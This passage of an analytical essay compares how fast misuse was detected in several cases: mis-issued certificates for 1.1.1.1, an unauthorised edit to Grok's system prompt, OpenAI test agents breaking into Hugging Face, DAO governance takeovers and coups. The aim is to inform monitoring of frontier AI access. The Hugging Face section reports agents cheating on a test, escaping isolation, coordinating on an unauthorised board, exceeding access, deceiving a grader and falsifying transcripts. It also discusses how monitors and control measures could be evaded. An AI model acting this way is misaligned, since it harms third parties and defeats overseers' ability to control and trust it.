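Cloudflare should have been unusually good at noticing the certificates, because it runs public logs and a monitoring service for its customers. But it admits to three failures in watching its own addresses. First, its system did not send alerts for certificates that named a numeric address like 1.1.1.1. Second, it lacked adequate filters, and it had too many names and certificates for its staff to review manually. Third, it had not switched on alerts for all its domains because they were so noisy. Fixing the first failure alone would therefore have produced an alert, but quite possibly staff would not have read it.

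The certificates were easy to recognise as wrong once somebody looked. They named a fictional company, TEST D.D., and websites that mostly did not exist. In *Incident Report*, the mailing-list post that Cloudflare's team picked up, Zhang (2025) used public search tools to identify the three valid certificates and cited the rules they appeared to break. By the next day, people on the thread had pointed out a Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and other certificates with obvious faults, such as website names containing spaces. Perincic later confirmed that the Oracle certificate was another test, which brought the total to 13.

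Fina's own reviewers had also missed the certificates, because they sampled only certificates that customers had ordered and mistakenly left out the test certificates. Fina had no working software to check certificates for errors before issuing them.

Unmitigated Risk (2025), a blog on web security, counted only about 201 unexpired certificates from the Fina unit that issued the faulty ones. A patient person could have looked through them in a day or two. Cloudflare was overwhelmed because it was searching for its own names across the certificates of every CA, whereas somebody who started from a small CA with lax controls would have had a short list. A frontier-access log might also be easier to read if its readers started with the few people who can use models without safeguards. However, the faulty certificates were easier to spot because they were marked "TEST", and a plotter's log entries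 would have no such label.

Cloudflare called the detection lucky because Fina did not need to log the certificates for them to work. Unlike browsers, most software that connects to services like 1.1.1.1 accepts unlogged certificates. Perincic disclosed that Fina had left 33 other valid certificates, of a type used in payment services, out of the logs. A malicious employee at Fina could have kept the 1.1.1.1 certificates out too, and they might then never have been noticed.

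### What limits the comparison

Nobody is known to have misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed the matching private keys, victims whose software trusted Fina, and a way to intercept their traffic. Fina said the keys never left its systems and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare searched old internet routing records and found no sign that anyone had diverted traffic for 1.1.1.1 on a large scale, but it could not have seen interception closer to the user.

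Microsoft's software and an EU trust service provider trusted Fina, but Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not by default. This reduced the danger, but it also gave fewer people a reason to monitor Fina. A forged certificate for a large bank, from a CA that every browser trusts, would probably be noticed in less than 561 days. Active misuse also creates victims who may notice something wrong, as the Gmail user in Iran did, whereas Fina's test certificates apparently had no victims.

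The quick response was also a best case, because no customer depended on the test certificates and so nobody asked Fina to delay revoking them. DigiCert's customers had asked for such a delay. Fina was slower to revoke its other faulty certificates. A participant in Zhang's thread listed several on 4 September in a message copied to Fina, and according to a comment on Perincic's report, they had still not been revoked on 19 September.

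The response took less than one of the 564 days between Fina's first certificate for 1.1.1.1 and its last revocation, counting from when Cloudflare's team picked up the report. A faster response would have made almost no difference, but a competent reader of the log could have cut the May certificate's 102-day life to two or three days. A log with attentive readers can cut most of the time an unauthorised certificate stays valid when that time runs to weeks or months, as it did for DigiNotar's Google certificate and several of Fina's. It would not have helped with the five certificates that Fina issued and revoked within 33 minutes, because an older log could have taken a full day to publish them.

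## Grok in 2025 and Hugging Face in 2026: detection times at two AI companies

Fina's test certificates apparently harmed nobody, so nobody had much reason to complain. Two incidents suggest that visible effects also speed up detection at AI companies. In May 2025, somebody made an unauthorised change to the instructions of Grok, a chatbot that answers questions in public on the social network X, and the resulting strange answers stopped within hours. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evidence of what the agents were doing was in OpenAI's internal records, and OpenAI began to stop them almost eight weeks after its staff first saw signs of trouble.

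### Grok's instructions

A chatbot's *system prompt* is the set of instructions its company places before every conversation. Users do not normally see it, and a single edit can affect everyone's answers at once, so permission to edit it is a form of privileged access.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which runs Grok, dated the unauthorised edit to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, in a statement quoted by Gizmodo. The edit directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, reported that Grok replied to dozens of posts with information about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when the posts were unrelated. In an example from Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, somebody had only asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary.

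The publication delay was close to zero, because anyone on X could read the replies as soon as Grok posted them. The other delays are harder to separate, because xAI gave a time for the edit but the news reports give none for the first complaint or the reversal. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), the behaviour lasted a few hours that Wednesday. If it ended before midnight Pacific time, the edit was in force for less than 21 hours, including the time taken to notice the problem, decide what to do and reverse the edit.

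xAI took longer to explain the edit. It ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer, and then posted a statement late on Thursday. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) appeared at 04:50 UTC on Friday, so the statement came at most about 42 hours after the edit. xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, and promised further checks. It did not name the person or, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted, say what had happened to the staff involved.

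Users could therefore see that something was wrong long before they knew the cause. Platformer reported that many of the replies were deleted, which removed some of the evidence. In an append-only log, those deletions would have been detectable.

xAI had blamed an unauthorised edit for an incident in February 2025 as well, as The Decoder (2025) points out. The February edit told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found it by reading the system prompt, which Grok would reveal when asked. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone and that the company reversed it once users pointed it out. Babuschkin did not say how long it had been in place, so the notice delay is unknown.

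After the May incident, xAI posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Anyone can now compare published versions, which should make an edit like February's easier to spot. But xAI decides when to update the public copy. An employee who bypassed review to edit the live prompt could leave the public copy unchanged, and readers could not tell that the two differed. The proposal to publish a hash of each deployed version of a model would help here if the hash also covered the system prompt. Readers also cannot see from the published prompts who changed them.

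The May edit was unusually easy to catch because it made Grok talk about South Africa to people who had asked about baseball. An edit that slightly slanted Grok's answers about one politician would have been less conspicuous, and in private conversations, other people would have had no public replies to compare. Even a detection delay of a few hours may be too long if somebody uses a chatbot to spread a false order or a false election result on the day of a coup.

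### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in an environment designed to isolate them from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test. The dates in the table come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The time of the last action comes from Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). All times are in UTC.

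| Date | Event | Days from the first breach |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | 46 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, takes the affected service offline and revokes the agents' credentials | 6 before |
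| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests | 4 before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Agents take the last action that Hugging Face could recover | 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 5 after |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems | 8 after |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests | 8 after |
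| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the break-in | 10 after |

OpenAI got an alert eight days and seven hours after the first breach and began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. The break-in at Hugging Face had ended almost six days before the alert.

If the count starts with the first signs instead, OpenAI responded about eight days too late. Hugging Face could not undo the exposure of its data, so the first breach can serve as the point of no return. Somebody at OpenAI had seen forbidden behaviour before the breach. That left a lead time of about 46 days, but the company took about 54 to respond. The notice delay arguably ended with that sighting, because the team knew that the internet access was not allowed. On that reading, most of the 54 days was decision delay.

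Information did not always reach the people who could act on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the incident of 5 July were unaware of the message board and of what it meant that agents were communicating. Another team had seen some of this activity in late May, and the staff who investigated the alert of 27 June had also found the message board.

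Those staff also had an innocent explanation for the suspicious activity. They traced it to a test of hacking ability, where some such activity is normal, and the on-call staff quickly advised that the test need not stop. That decision was the best chance to prevent the break-in, which was still two weeks away.

On 5 July the evidence was harder to dismiss, because the agents' activity had crashed an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and fixed the weakness it had found. But the agents found another weakness and regained internet access less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. The shutdown had only interrupted the misuse, so the enforcement delay had not ended.

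*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The *Times* had seen messages, but the claim that no extra security followed comes from the employees. If their account is right, the people deciding whether to slow down were also responsible for the release schedule.

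In the five and a half hours on 19 July, the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that OpenAI used to monitor its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. An agent had also created an administrator account, which responders did not delete until 00:55 the next morning, almost 13 hours after the alert. This was fast by the standards of web security, where a CA has 24 hours to revoke even a forged certificate, but AI agents can do a great deal within a few hours.

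### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face ended the break-in about 58 hours after the first breach. It had far less information about the agents than OpenAI did, but it was the victim, and its own systems were behaving strangely.

Hugging Face could have detected the break-in faster. Most of it took place over a weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) explains that several of the company's security systems produced signals at the time, but no one raised their priority. Cloudflare had a similar problem with the 1.1.1.1 certificates, in that it had more alerts than its staff could use. Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a serious signal would now reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

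An AI system that sorts security signals detected the break-in at Hugging Face, and other AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken people days. This is encouraging for a frontier-access log, because its readers might face a similar volume of entries. But the commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused much of the work, because their safeguards could not distinguish somebody investigating an attack from somebody carrying one out. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's models. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. Outsiders investigating the misuse of a powerful model may likewise need an AI system that its developer cannot restrict or switch off.

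When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose model was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. The two companies linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

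A public log might have saved some of those four days. If it had shown that OpenAI was running hacking tests on an unreleased model with reduced safeguards that week, Hugging Face would have had an obvious company to call. But OpenAI might not have been the only candidate. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

The public waited much longer for the full history. The disclosure OpenAI (2026) published on 21 July did not mention the signs in May or the alert in June. Both appeared in the technical report of 26 August, three months after the first signs.

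### Whether better monitoring would have been in time

The safeguards in OpenAI's products might have caught the agents earlier, but OpenAI has not estimated how much earlier. One safeguard is a second AI model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on records of the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it examined. This result measures how much the reviewer would have caught, but it can't be converted into days or hours of earlier detection.

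OpenAI does give a time for a different safeguard, chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an AI model checks another model's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating or sabotage. OpenAI estimates that the system it was running by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been over nine days before the alert of 19 July. Before the incident, OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most internal use of coding agents this way, but not these tests.

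The estimate may be too favourable. OpenAI is judging its own system after the fact, and while investigating the incident it used what it had learned to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The estimate still seems plausible, because the agents often discussed their plans openly in their reasoning.

A day's warning would have been enough only if somebody had acted on it, and in June even two weeks' warning was not enough. OpenAI has since made a pause the default response to the most severe alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. If the alert is among the most severe, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If everyone keeps to these targets, the tests stop about an hour after the monitor detects the problem. According to OpenAI's report, the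 staff on call are still responsible for the pause and the company is working towards automatic shutdown, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI* describes the pause as automatic.

### If a person had been responsible

The agents were trying to pass a test, not to seize power. A person misusing privileged access would differ from them in several ways, most of which would make the person harder to stop.

A frontier-access log that recorded only human use would not have exposed the agents. Its entry would have shown a researcher running an unreleased model with reduced safeguards to test its hacking ability. That entry would have been true, and the work was authorised. The trouble was visible only in records of what the model did next. A plotter who wanted to break into a defence ministry could describe the work in the same words. To catch this, the log would need to include some account of the model's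 actions, or at least let an independent reader check the stated purpose against them.

The agents were also conspicuous. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions, and at OpenAI they overloaded a service that other work depended on. A patient insider looking for a single weakness might leave far fewer traces, although one who ran hundreds of agents could easily be just as conspicuous.

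The agents also made little effort to hide from people. OpenAI found that they openly discussed deceiving the automated grader in their reasoning, but it saw little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, whereas OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see. A human plotter would mainly want to deceive other people, and would not have to write the plan down where a monitor could read it. Chain-of-thought monitoring might still flag a model that was stealing data on a plotter's orders, but it would have less to find if each request looked like ordinary security work.

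Human misuse might be easier to attribute. OpenAI had to work out which test the suspicious activity of 19 July came from, and then whether it was connected to Hugging Face. With an access log, the company would start from a particular person's account and could question or suspend that person. This assumes the plotter has not borrowed a colleague's account.

The greatest difference is that nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in to continue. Once the company understood what had happened, it assigned teams from across the business to the response and locked away the model mainly responsible within days. A senior insider could have told the on-call staff that the activity was authorised, kept the monitors off a sensitive project or restricted the investigation to loyal colleagues. Even well-intentioned staff accepted an innocent explanation on 27 June, and they would presumably have accepted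 it more readily from an executive. The five and a half hours of 19 July are therefore closer to a best case than to an estimate for a company whose leaders are part of the plot.

A company also decides who investigates it. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff involved in investigating the break-in. Three former employees published a letter responding to the allegations about their dismissals, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. A leader who wanted to obstruct an investigation would have the same power to dismiss people, though the dispute does not show that OpenAI obstructed this one.

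Outside authorities could in principle overrule such a leader, depending on the reporting deadlines and shutdown powers the law gives them. In the Hugging Face case they moved slowly. The company had told law enforcement agencies about the break-in by 16 July. According to CyberScoop, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 24 August, 44 days after the first breach. But the incident was already over, so they had less reason to hurry than during an attack.

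Hugging Face was able to cut the agents off from its network without waiting for any of them or for OpenAI's permission. An organisation under attack from a rogue executive's AI could do the same, whatever the executive's rank. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, and the agents kept working inside OpenAI's for another six days.

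## Beanstalk and Compound: takeovers recorded on a public ledger

The evidence about OpenAI's agents was split between two companies' private records, and the companies took days to connect it. On a public blockchain, everyone can read the same records within seconds. Some blockchain projects let their users vote on how to spend a shared treasury, and several times someone has gathered enough votes to try to take it. In April 2022, an attacker took about $77 million from Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, a day after posting the proposal that made the theft possible. In July 2024, a group won a vote to invest about $24 million of the funds of Compound, a lending service, in a scheme of its own. The group gave up the money in a deal made during a mandatory two-day wait.

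### Votes that take effect automatically

A *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO) is a project that its members govern through programs on a blockchain. Voting power comes from tokens, which anyone can buy, much like shares in a company. A proposal has a description for people to read and a program to run. If the proposal passes, anyone can trigger the program without an official's approval. The program might move money or change the project's rules. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 large DAOs and found that 24 vote on the blockchain itself. The rest vote elsewhere and rely on trusted people to carry out the result.

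Beanstalk and Compound run on Ethereum, which adds a block to its public ledger about every 12 seconds. Each proposal, token purchase and vote appears in the next block, so the publication delay is close to zero. The record is also complete, because a vote that is not on the ledger does not count.

Reading the record is harder because, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out, voters see a proposal's description but not what its program will do once it runs. In May 2023, members of the Tornado Cash project approved what looked like a copy of an earlier proposal. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, reports that the proposal's author had added a function that erased the program after the vote, and then put a malicious program in its place.

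Many DAOs also have a *timelock*, a mandatory wait before an approved action takes effect. During the wait, people who dislike the result can withdraw their money, and in some projects somebody can cancel the action. Pahari and colleagues found that nine of the DAOs that vote on the blockchain had no timelock, while the others had waits of between one and three days.

### Beanstalk's day of warning

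Beanstalk issued a digital currency, the Bean, that was meant to stay at one dollar. People who deposited Beans or certain other assets received voting power in return. Proposals normally took seven days, but an emergency rule allowed one to take effect after 24 hours if it had two thirds of the voting power behind it. PostQuantum's *How a $1B Flash Loan Led to the $182M Beanstalk Farms Exploit* gives the times in UTC:

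- **16 April, 08:38.** The attacker buys about 213,000 Beans and soon deposits them, which gives enough voting power to make a proposal.
- **16 April, 10:54.** The attacker posts the first of two proposals, numbers 18 and 19.
- **17 April, 12:24.** The attacker borrows $1 billion, gains a majority and empties the treasury.
- **17 April, 17:36.** Beanstalk's developers confirm the attack, having just paused the system.

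Buying Beans was ordinary, so the first illegitimate act on the record was the proposal, which makes the lead time 25.5 hours.

The attacker used a *flash loan*, which the borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction. If the borrower cannot repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the loan, so the lender asks for no security. In one transaction, the attacker borrowed the money, exchanged it for assets that Beanstalk accepted, deposited them to get more than two thirds of the voting power, and invoked the emergency rule. Proposal 18's program then sent Beanstalk's deposits to the attacker, who repaid the loan and kept the rest. This method would have failed under the ordinary seven-day route. gmhacker.eth explains in *Hack Analysis* that the ordinary route counted votes only after voting had closed, when borrowed money could no longer buy any.

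*Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the development team, Beanstalk Farms, puts the theft at about $77 million in assets other than Beans. Feichtinger and colleagues put the total damage at about $182 million. The higher figure includes the Beans, which got most of their value from the stolen assets.

The proposal was public for a full day, but without its most important part, the malicious program. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) explains that the attacker had not yet put that program on the blockchain when making the proposal, so nobody could inspect it. The attacker did not yet have a majority either. Until 12:24 on 17 April, anyone checking the votes would have seen a newcomer with a small deposit.

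At an online town hall after the theft, Beanstalk's three founders recalled noticing that proposals 18 and 19 were the first ever posted without the development team's knowledge. They assumed proposal 18 was a duplicate of proposal 19, which had a readable program that would donate $250,000 to Ukraine. They also believed the voting system was secure against this sort of attack. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake when they found an innocent explanation for the alert of 27 June.

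Yet the founders probably could have stopped the theft. They owned Beanstalk's main program, and after the attack they used their owner privileges to pause the system and switch off voting. The same privileges would presumably have worked the day before, so the decision and enforcement delays might have been minutes, but the notice delay alone was longer than the lead time. Even with earlier notice, suspending voting would have been a bold step in a project that was supposed to run without leaders, especially over a proposal that appeared to be a donation to Ukraine.

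Beanstalk's developers had little leverage after the theft. They offered the attacker a bounty for returning 90% of the money (Morris, 2022, *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*). The attacker instead sent it through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, and nobody had recovered it by October 2022.

More time on public view would not necessarily have helped. Feichtinger and colleagues describe an October 2023 attack on Synthetify, a project whose members had stopped voting. Over two months the attacker posted more than 20 pointless proposals to see whether anyone would object during the seven-day voting periods. Nobody did, so the attacker posted a proposal to take the treasury, and it passed unopposed.

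### Compound's Proposal 289

Compound's members had much more warning. On 24 July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by a pseudonymous investor, Humpy, proposed that Compound invest 499,000 of its COMP tokens in goldCOMP, a scheme the group had created. Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), a voting website's copy of Proposal 289, contains the supporters' case. They argued that Compound had a large store of COMP earning no interest, and that the group would invest 5% of it for a year to produce an income. They also said that a program called the Trust Setup would limit what the group could do with the tokens, and that only Compound's voters could authorise investments or withdrawals.

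Critics thought the limits were too weak. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) quotes the trading firm Wintermute, which objected that only the Golden Boys could carry out a withdrawal, so Compound's voters could not get the money back if the group refused. Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin, Compound's security adviser, called the proposal an apparent attempt to steal funds. Humpy replied that this was misleading because the Trust Setup did not permit theft. Someone Humpy had named as a controller of the scheme had not known about the vote, but described the group from past dealings as "self-serving but good actors".

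The dispute was also about control of later votes. *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, by alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues, calculated that the tokens would raise the group's share of all COMP from 6% to 11%. Few holders vote, so the analysts thought that share would be enough to dominate Compound.

Lewellen had published a warning 11 weeks earlier, on 7 May, as Haig reports in *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack*. The group had asked for 92,000 COMP that month. A previously unknown participant and a few linked accounts had gathered about 325,000 of the 400,000 votes needed to make a vote valid. Opponents defeated the May proposal easily, and a second one in July.

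Proposal 289 nevertheless passed on Sunday 28 July, by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Pahari and colleagues found that 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, too late for opponents to find more votes. The group had bought tokens through 29 accounts over four months and borrowed about 118,000 more from Compound. Each purchase was public, but the ledger gives account numbers rather than names, and people on Compound's forum still believed the group had about 325,000 votes, less than half the true number. Meanwhile, the group could see its opponents' running total and work out how many votes it needed. alextnetto.eth and colleagues suspect that the group had made its second proposal as bait, to find out how many votes the opposition could gather. If so, the public record helped the group more than its critics.

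### Two days to respond

Compound's timelock now held up the transfer for 48 hours. About an hour after the vote, an opponent submitted Proposal 290, which would have moved control of the timelock from Compound's voting system to a small group of trusted members. But it had to go through the same stages as any other proposal. The table assumes that the timelock on 289 started at once and that voting on 290 would have lasted as long as voting on 289.

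| Time after Proposal 289 passed | Proposal 289 | Proposal 290 |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 hour | Waiting in the timelock | Submitted |
| About 45 hours | Waiting in the timelock | Voting opens |
| 48 hours | Transfer can go ahead | Voting continues |
| Between 4 and 5 days | Transfer can go ahead | Voting closes |
| Between 6 and 7 days | Transfer can go ahead | Takes effect, if approved |

The start of voting mattered because Compound counts the tokens that people hold at that moment. The Golden Boys would have received Compound's own 499,000 tokens about three hours too late to use them against Proposal 290. They would still have had the votes with which they had just won, so their opponents would have needed to find more votes.

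Haig, in *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers*, presents Proposal 290 as a way to block the Golden Boys. Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product* reports that the defensive proposals would not have stopped Proposal 289 from going through, and the timing supports this. The group could have had the tokens for more than four days before Proposal 290 took effect, so it could at best have limited what they did next.

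So on 29 July Compound's head of business development, Bryan Colligan, offered to share 30% of Compound's reserves each year with people who locked up their COMP, through a product that Compound would control. In return, Humpy had to cancel Proposal 289 before midnight. Humpy missed that deadline, according to CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024), but publicly approved the deal and then cancelled the proposal. Bankless had expected the transfer on 30 July, so the agreement came hours, or at most a day, before that.

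It would be fairer to call this a settlement, though OpenZeppelin's *Strengthening DeFi* counts it as an attack prevented. Compound kept $24 million but promised a regular income to holders of COMP, and the Golden Boys held a lot of COMP. They also had a reason to settle, because they would have lost money if people had abandoned Compound. The price of COMP had already dropped about 7% in the day after the vote. Beanstalk's attacker had no such stake, having repaid the loan and left within seconds.

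Compound later gave a committee of trusted members the power to cancel malicious proposals, but only until a set date. According to Tally, that power expired in February 2025 before anyone proposed renewing it, and expired again that September. During those gaps, Compound again had nobody who could veto a proposal.

### What made the difference

Compound's members recognised the threat, had two days between the vote and its effect, and faced opponents who were willing to bargain. Beanstalk had none of these advantages, so we cannot tell from these two cases alone how much each one contributed. At Beanstalk, recognising the threat might have been enough, because the founders could pause the system. It was not enough at Compound, where the proposal passed even though everyone involved had been warned for weeks. Without the two-day timelock, the group could have taken the tokens that Sunday.

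The timing of Beanstalk's 24-hour wait mattered as much as its length. The wait came before the attacker had a majority or had published the program, when there was little to see. If even a few hours had separated the vote from the transfer, people would have seen a stranger suddenly acquire two thirds of the voting power, and the founders could have paused the protocol. A waiting period for access to an AI model would likewise be more useful after the suspicious step than before it.

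Other DAOs offer some evidence on who needs to be able to act to stop a takeover. Pahari and colleagues examined ten attempts to take over a DAO by acquiring tokens. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted person or group could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. At Yuan Finance, somebody had a veto but did not use it, and the attack succeeded.

Members who can't veto a takeover can sometimes stop it with a credible threat. In November 2023 an attacker gained enough votes to take the remaining funds of the project Indexed Finance. Its members had proposed a day earlier to lock the same funds away forever, so their proposal would take effect first. The attacker withdrew in exchange for about $10,000, according to Feichtinger and colleagues. Compound's Proposal 290 was a weaker threat because it would have taken effect too late.

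### Money on a ledger and power over a state

These takeovers were over money, and the losers had ways out that citizens lack. Compound's users could withdraw their deposits during the two-day timelock, but few people could leave a country that quickly. The losers can sometimes also start again. Within two days of the theft, Beanstalk's developers were planning a relaunch using records of what everyone had owned before it. After an attacker took about $50 million from an early project called The DAO in 2016, most of the Ethereum community moved to a new version of the blockchain in which the theft had not happened. In such cases the point of no return is less final than it looks, although Beanstalk never recovered the stolen money.

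The Golden Boys also had no power to dismiss or arrest their critics. They could outvote Lewellen, but the opposition was free to organise for the whole two days. A usurper who controlled the police might use the same two days to break up the opposition.

The comparison is too pessimistic in another respect. Beanstalk's program transferred the money automatically as soon as the attacker met its conditions, so no one had a chance to refuse. People seizing a state have usually needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders, which takes time and gives them a chance to disobey.

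## South Korea, Niger and Benin: coups that were public within hours

In most coups, the plotters publicise the takeover themselves by seizing a television station and announcing that they are in charge, often before it is true. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who interviewed officers on both sides of several coups, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers tend to join the side they expect to win, so plotters try to make success look certain. If Singh is right, publicity can help a power grab as well as stop one.

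The public knew about each of these three cases within hours, but they ended differently. South Korea's president declared martial law on television in December 2024 and had to lift it six hours later. Soldiers in Niger overthrew the president in July 2023, and their leader was still in power three years later. Soldiers in Benin announced in December 2025 that they had removed the president, but he was back on television that evening.

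### Why soldiers join the likely winner

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) contrasts Singh's account with two older ones, which treat a coup either as a small battle, won by the faster and more skilful side, or as an election among officers, won by the more popular side. Singh thinks neither fits well. Both sides want to rule the country, so they usually avoid fighting that would ruin it. Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana also said that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side, both for their own interests and for the sake of the soldiers under their command.

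Game theorists call this a coordination game. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an officer prefers the government but above all wants to avoid fighting fellow soldiers. Defending the government alongside the rest of the army is worth 2 to this officer, joining the rest of the army in a coup is worth 1, and ending up on the opposite side from everyone else is worth 0. If the officer thinks there is a probability *p* that the others will back the coup, joining it is worth *p* on average and staying loyal is worth 2(1 − *p*). Joining is the better choice once *p* is above two thirds. An announcement that raises the officer's estimate from 50% to 70% is therefore enough to make the officer join the coup, even though the officer still prefers the government.

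Singh describes how plotters exploit this in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, an interview from 2016. Plotters usually claim to be in control before they are, but commanders who believe the claim support them, and it becomes true. It helps if everyone hears the claim at the same time. A commander who sees it on national television knows that the other commanders have seen it too, and can guess how they will react. This is known as *common knowledge*. Singh doubted that Twitter could produce it, because Twitter spread information privately.

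Singh compiled a database of all known coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and sorted them by the rank of their leaders. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup* reports that almost 70% of attempts from the top of the armed forces succeeded, compared with just over 40% from the middle ranks and under 30% from the lowest. Singh argues that generals have the connections and influence to persuade others that the coup is already certain to succeed. But generals also command more troops, so the figures would also fit the theory that coups are battles.

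The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is better evidence because the stronger side lost. The plotters had the support of the top military officers and far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. Orbach recounts Singh's argument that Yeltsin's camp won through misinformation, by convincing the army and the public that the plotters were decrepit old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would disobey, and cancelled the attack on parliament at the last moment.

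Critics think Singh overstates the importance of information relative to loyalty. Beth Rabinowitz, a political scientist who reviewed the book in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, points to a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana. The plotters controlled the news and confused senior officers, which Singh counts in favour of the theory, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them anyway. Rabinowitz also suggests that a convincing broadcast may result from other advantages. Plotters may be unable to make a credible case against a popular government, even if they control many transmitters.

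Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana and that the database leaves out everything before 1950. In the plot against Hitler in July 1944, the conspirators told other officers that the whole army had joined them. Their support collapsed after the radio announced that Hitler was alive, because both sides believed that German soldiers would not follow anyone else while he lived. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebel officers held much of the city centre and seemed to be winning over undecided generals until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. In both cases officers tried to guess what others would do, as Singh's theory predicts, but their guesses depended on whom they thought other soldiers saw as the rightful ruler.

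Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 is the hardest case for Singh's theory. The rebels took over the state broadcaster and had their statement read out, as Singh would have advised. President Erdoğan then appeared on another channel through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Singh replied in the WNYC interview that the rebels had made two mistakes: they had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement, so no general staked a reputation on it, and they failed to shut down the other channel in time. Both points are plausible, but the theory becomes difficult to disprove if every failed broadcast counts as a bad one. Orbach concludes more cautiously that plotters in a modern country can no longer silence the other side and have to compete with it.

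### What coup datasets count

About half of the coup attempts on the most widely used list succeeded. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state to remove the chief executive. An attempt counts as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. According to *Coups and Regimes*, the list has grown to 491 attempts since 1950. Every attempt on the list was open by definition, so exposure once an attempt is under way evidently fails to stop about half of them.

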